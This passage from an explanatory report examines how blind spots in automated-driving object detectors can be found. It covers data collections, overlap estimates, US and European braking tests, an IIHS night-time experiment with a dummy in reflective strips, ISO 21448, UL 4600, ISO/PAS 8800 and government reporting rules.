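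A collection also becomes less useful as developers use it. If a team retrains its detector until it finds all 50 kinds of object in a collection, a perfect score is weak evidence that the detector will find other kinds. A team can get a better idea of how the detector handles unfamiliar objects by keeping some kinds out of training and testing only on those.

Companies can build new collections from their own recordings. According to Tech Brew, the self-driving company Motional has replaced manual searches of its data with a machine-learning system that uses audio, video and lidar. Like Waymo's Critic, this system may miss the same objects the driving software misses.

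### When the search has the same gap

Each of these methods depends on something that can have the same gap as the detector. A collection or a simulator's library contains only the objects its makers thought to include. Subgroup discovery works only if a labeller has marked the missed object. The newer versions also need a language model to suggest the right condition and a vision-language model to recognise it. Metamorphic testing needs no labels, but the detector has to find the object in at least one version of the scene.

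Vassilev and colleagues say it is inherently difficult to cover all possible scenarios with data. The Apple team similarly acknowledges that statistics may not reveal a failure if the evaluation data contain too few examples of it, and that automatically generated conditions may never be complete. The team suggests combining automated searches more closely with human reasoning.

Running two different searches lets testers estimate how many blind spots both missed. Suppose a subgroup search finds 12 blind spots, a simulator search finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The subgroup search found 6 of the simulator search's 10, so if the two searches are independent, it probably finds about 60% of all blind spots. The estimated total is then 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two searches found 16 between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

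Suppose instead that both searches use the same list of object types, and nine blind spots turn up in both. The same calculation then gives a total of about 13, which is the number the searches have already found. The large overlap may only reflect the shared list, so this result doesn't prove that no blind spots remain. The estimate is more informative if the searches draw on different sources, such as crash reports for one and unlabelled recordings for the other.

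## What official tests and safety standards require

Developers largely decide which of these searches to run, but regulators, rating bodies and standards committees set some minimum requirements. Some are performance tests, in which a tester drives a finished car at a target and records whether it stops. Others are process standards, which specify the analysis, testing and monitoring that a developer must carry out and document.

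### The US emergency-braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes a test in which a car approaches a stopped imitation car at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h and has to stop without touching it and without help from the driver. In tests between 70 and 100 km/h, the tester also presses the brake one second after the warning. Other tests use a slower or braking car ahead, an adult mannequin that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and a child mannequin that emerges from behind parked cars. Some of the tests with the adult mannequin take place in darkness.

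NHTSA can choose any speed within each range, so a manufacturer can't tune its software to a few known speeds. A system that ignored everything stationary, as some older ones did at motorway speeds, would fail the stopped-car test.

No test includes a trailer across the lane. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) defines a lead vehicle as a test device that faces the same way as the car, in the same lane, and specifies what the device looks like from behind, including the tail lamps, number plate and two tyres. The Delray Beach crash differs from these tests in that the trailer was side-on, the car was travelling at 111 km/h, and the sun had not risen. Every test with a vehicle ahead takes place in daylight.

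Testers also avoid rain, fog and smoke, and they don't drive towards a low sun or under bridges and overhead signs. This makes results repeatable, but glare and airborne dust are the conditions NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's crashes. Without a bridge on the track, the tests also can't show whether a car can tell a bridge from a trailer. The standard includes only two checks for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and then between two parked imitation cars, and it must not brake sharply for either.

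The standard also requires the car to continuously detect its own malfunctions, including poor performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and to show a warning light. It currently includes no test of this requirement, but NHTSA has now proposed one, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

These limits are easier to defend if the aim is to prevent common crashes. In 2019, US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, which killed 1,798 people. Crashes also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. Adding a test with a side-on trailer would probably save few more lives, though it would reveal more about blind spots.

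The main deadline for automatic emergency braking is 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that braking systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some headlines describe the extension as final.

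The carmakers' main US trade group has also sued to block the rule. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the group calls the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h unrealistic. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

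### Ratings for car buyers

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. It can't stop a car from going on sale, but manufacturers design cars to earn its top rating of five stars. Since 2023, its tests have included a car that crosses the test car's path at a junction, so a system that ignored every vehicle seen from the side would lose points. But the target is shaped like a passenger car, with bodywork that reaches almost to the road. A semitrailer has a long gap beneath it, so a car could pass this test and still fail to detect a trailer.

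Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols add variations on the standard test scenes, called robustness layers, so software that works only in one exact scene is less likely to pass. But the tests can only reveal blind spots involving the chosen targets and variations.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, revised its test of braking for other vehicles in 2024. The test now uses a semitrailer as well as a car and a motorcycle. But the test car approaches the trailer from behind, and in those trials the institute scores only the warning to the driver, not the braking.

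NHTSA's consumer ratings will also cover braking for pedestrians, but the agency postponed this to the 2027 model year. Carmakers had complained that NHTSA had not published the test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

### Reflective strips on a standard dummy

A standard test can reveal more if testers change one thing about the target. In January 2025, IIHS published an experiment on nighttime pedestrian detection using three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three used cameras, and two also had radar. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), researchers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from the near side in some runs and from the far side in others.

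The researchers dressed it in black, in white, in a highly reflective running jacket over black clothing, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers to recognise the movement of a person walking. The road lighting was off, at 10 lux or at the federally recommended 20 lux. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
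|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, in which the dummy wore strips in 10 lux of light and the car still slowed by more than 80%. Over all 167 runs, including some with high beams and a black-clad dummy, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%.

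The evidence is clearest at 20 lux, where adding strips to black clothing cut the Mazda's average speed reduction from 84% to zero and the Honda's from 39% to zero. On the unlit road, the Honda using low beams did not slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether the strips made a difference.

The researchers usually stopped after two failures in a row, which implies about 12 runs with strips for each car. If the runs were independent, a system that responded half the time would fail all 12 only about once in 4,100 sets of runs. These results are strong evidence of a consistent failure on this dummy, but not of how the cars respond to real road workers, who usually wear their strips on bright orange or yellow clothing. The researchers did not test strips on those colors.

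The experiment measured braking, so it can't show whether the detector output nothing or later software discarded a weak detection. Kidd and Spivey suggest the systems may have interpreted the strips as separate shapes instead of a whole person.

The ordinary tests would not have revealed this. IIHS had given the CR-V "advanced", its second-highest rating, in an earlier night-time test where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. The mannequins for FMVSS 127 also have black torsos and blue legs, so a car could meet the federal standard and still drive into someone wearing reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly, and they want testing organisations to add more kinds of clothing. That would help reveal problems with clothing, but only with the kinds that someone thinks to test.

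### What ISO 21448 requires

In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. It is meant to address even hazards that nobody has thought of yet. ISO 21448 applies, for example, when a camera works but its detector doesn't recognise a trailer, while a broken camera comes under an older standard, ISO 26262.

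The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Applied to a car with a blind spot for white trailers, it might give these examples:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | A white trailer across the lane, once engineers have found the problem | The same trailer before anyone has noticed the problem |
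| Not hazardous | A stopped car that the system reliably detects from behind | A new type of delivery van that the system happens to detect well |

Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the work is finding triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario that set off a dangerous response by exposing a weakness in the system. For example, a pale trailer against a bright sky is a triggering condition because cameras depend on contrast.

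Suppose a team is developing emergency braking that uses a camera and radar. For the white trailer, the main steps would be roughly these:

1. The team describes the system and where drivers may use it, including highways with side roads.
2. It identifies the failure to brake for an obstacle across the lane as a hazard and sets a limit on the acceptable risk.
3. It looks for weaknesses and triggering conditions. One engineer notes that the camera needs contrast, and another that the radar filter discards vehicles crossing at right angles. Together, these point to the white trailer.
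4. It changes the design, for example by keeping more radar echoes, retraining the detector or preventing use on roads with cross traffic.
5. It tests the trailer in different light and from different angles.
6. It searches for hazards that it has not listed, for example by driving at random or generating simulated scenes.
7. It judges the remaining risk, decides whether to release the system and monitors it in service.

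If the team thinks of the trailer in step 3, the process can reveal the problem before any crash. This is easier with a written rule, such as the radar filter's, than with a learned detector.

If nobody anticipates a dangerous scenario, the team has to find it in step 6. If a trailer blocks the lane side-on once in a million hours of driving, a team that drives 100,000 hours at random has about a 10% chance of meeting even one. If the system misses that trailer but the trailer clears the lane in time, the drive looks uneventful unless a person or another sensor records the miss. A targeted search could do better, but ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a particular search or a universal number of test miles.

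How broadly a team words a triggering condition also affects which hazards it tests. After the Williston crash, a team might have recorded "white trailer against a bright sky", tested that scene and marked the hazard as resolved. That condition would not have covered the Delray Beach crash, where a trailer crossed before sunrise. "Any large vehicle seen from the side" would have covered both crashes but required far more tests. The standard can require a team to define its triggering conditions without ensuring that the team chooses the right breadth.

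### Safety cases and warning signs in service

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman wrote the original proposal, and the organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement first published the standard in 2020. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It also lists many hazards and pitfalls the argument must address, but it doesn't set a pass mark for detecting pedestrians or trailers.

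One claim might be that the car detects any vehicle across its lane early enough to stop. The evidence could include simulated trailers, track tests and an analysis of the training data. An independent assessor would then check the argument for gaps, such as tests that show trailers only from behind.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated, even if there has been no crash. This makes indicators more useful than a crash count for finding blind spots.

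For example, a developer could count late detections, in which an object first appears in the car's world model when it is already within braking distance, although nothing had hidden it earlier. Suppose the safety case allows one late detection per 10,000 hours, and the fleet drives 10,000 hours a day. If late detections occur at that rate and are independent, five or more should happen in one day only about once in 270 days. A day with five is a good reason to investigate, and several such days in a month would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the limit.

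This indicator works for a trailer that the system detects late, but not for one it never detects, because the count uses the system's own object list. To cover complete misses, the developer needs an indicator from another source, such as large lidar clusters in the lane that match no detected object. An indicator can reveal an unlisted kind of object as long as its measurement doesn't share the detector's blind spot.

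### Rules for training data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) Developers have to treat a dataset much like a safety-related component. They have to state what the data must contain, check the recordings and labels against those requirements, analyse the effects of gaps and errors, and keep the data up to date after release.

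Checking a dataset against a specification could prevent some blind spots that a test of the finished car would miss. If the specification requires the data to include every type of vehicle that may cross the road, a reviewer can notice that a detector was trained only on a "car" label that excludes lorries, as KITTI's does. The reviewer could also require separate results for trailers seen from the side. But if the specification omits recumbent bicycles, a dataset without any could still meet every requirement.

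### Government rules for automated driving

Governments use different mixtures of tests, audits and incident reports. The main rules and proposals are as follows:

| Rule-maker | What the developer has to show about perception | What it has to report from service |
|---|---|---|
| UN, Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021 | Results of track tests with vehicles, pedestrians and a blocked lane, and ways to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten sensor range | Critical incidents, such as collisions |
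| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles | Safety documents, an audited safety management system and test results | Safety-relevant occurrences, including some without a crash |
| US federal government | No approval of driving software before sale | Crashes above set thresholds, under an order last revised in June 2025 |
| China, pilot permits and a 2025 draft standard for driver assistance | Test results and safety documents for each permitted model, with mandatory tests of driver assistance under the draft | Accidents involving automated driving or driver assistance |

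UN regulations are binding only in countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan but not the United States or China. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it on for a vote planned for June. The draft would extend the approach from lane keeping to automated driving in general, requiring a safety case, audits, tests and in-service monitoring.

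US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall later. The agency proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would have undergone independent assessments and supplied more data. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

On the same day, NHTSA proposed to allow driverless cars without a brake pedal. These cars would still have to meet the existing limits on stopping distance, but the distance would be measured from when the driving system sends the electronic command to brake. This is a reasonable way to test brakes, but a car that would fail to detect a trailer, and so never send the command, could still pass.

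China approved its first two car models for conditional automated driving in December 2025, on limited routes. Its draft standard for driver assistance, published three months earlier, would make some tests mandatory from 2027. These tests could reveal blind spots involving the objects used as test targets, but the pilot permits for automated driving also rely on what developers disclose about their own systems.

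Reporting rules in the US and EU have a similar gap. A manufacturer can report a near miss only if someone or something has detected it. If a car drives towards a trailer it hasn't detected and the trailer clears the lane in time, the US order requires no report because there was no crash. The EU rule covers more kinds of event, but the manufacturer still has to know that one happened.

### Can process evidence replace measured performance?

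Supporters of process standards argue that no test track can hold every object a car will meet. If a rule consists of ten scenes, manufacturers will make sure their cars pass them, and a high score may be poor evidence of how the cars handle other scenes. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 at least require developers to look for hazards beyond a fixed set of scenes and to keep looking after release. An assessor can also find a bad assumption in a design document before anyone builds the car. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to relying on tests alone supports this position, because clean test results can't establish very low failure rates.

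Supporters of measured performance reply that a company can carry out every required step and still build a car that doesn't brake. The company also writes most of the documents, chooses many of its own thresholds and knows far more about the system than an assessor does. Track test results are harder to dispute, and testers could establish that Honda's and Mazda's cars failed to slow for the dummy in reflective strips without seeing either company's design records.

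US law favours tests, since it requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. NHTSA's 2024 rulemaking discussed whether documents showing a good engineering process could replace the tests for false braking, such as the steel plate test, but the standard it adopted does not allow this.

Carmakers object to strict performance tests for a different reason. According to Boursorama, their industry group warns that FMVSS 127 will make cars brake unpredictably unless it is substantially changed. This is plausible, because more sensitive systems usually raise more false alarms, and two simple checks can't rule out unnecessary braking on ordinary roads. But that risk is a reason to add tests for false braking rather than to accept documents in place of tests.

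Measured performance seems the better evidence of blind spots for objects that testers have thought of, and process evidence can't replace it. The argument for process standards is stronger for objects nobody has listed, because a fixed track test isn't designed to find them. Even then, the documents show only that a developer searched for such objects, and the search may have failed.

Regulators could make track tests less predictable by keeping some targets secret until the day of the test. Suppose a tester has 20 outfits and picks three at random each year, and a car fails to detect two of the 20. The tester would have a 28% chance of finding the failure in one year and an 81% chance over five. The manufacturer would also have a reason to make its system work with all 20, since it couldn't know which three to prepare for, but the test still wouldn't cover any other outfits.
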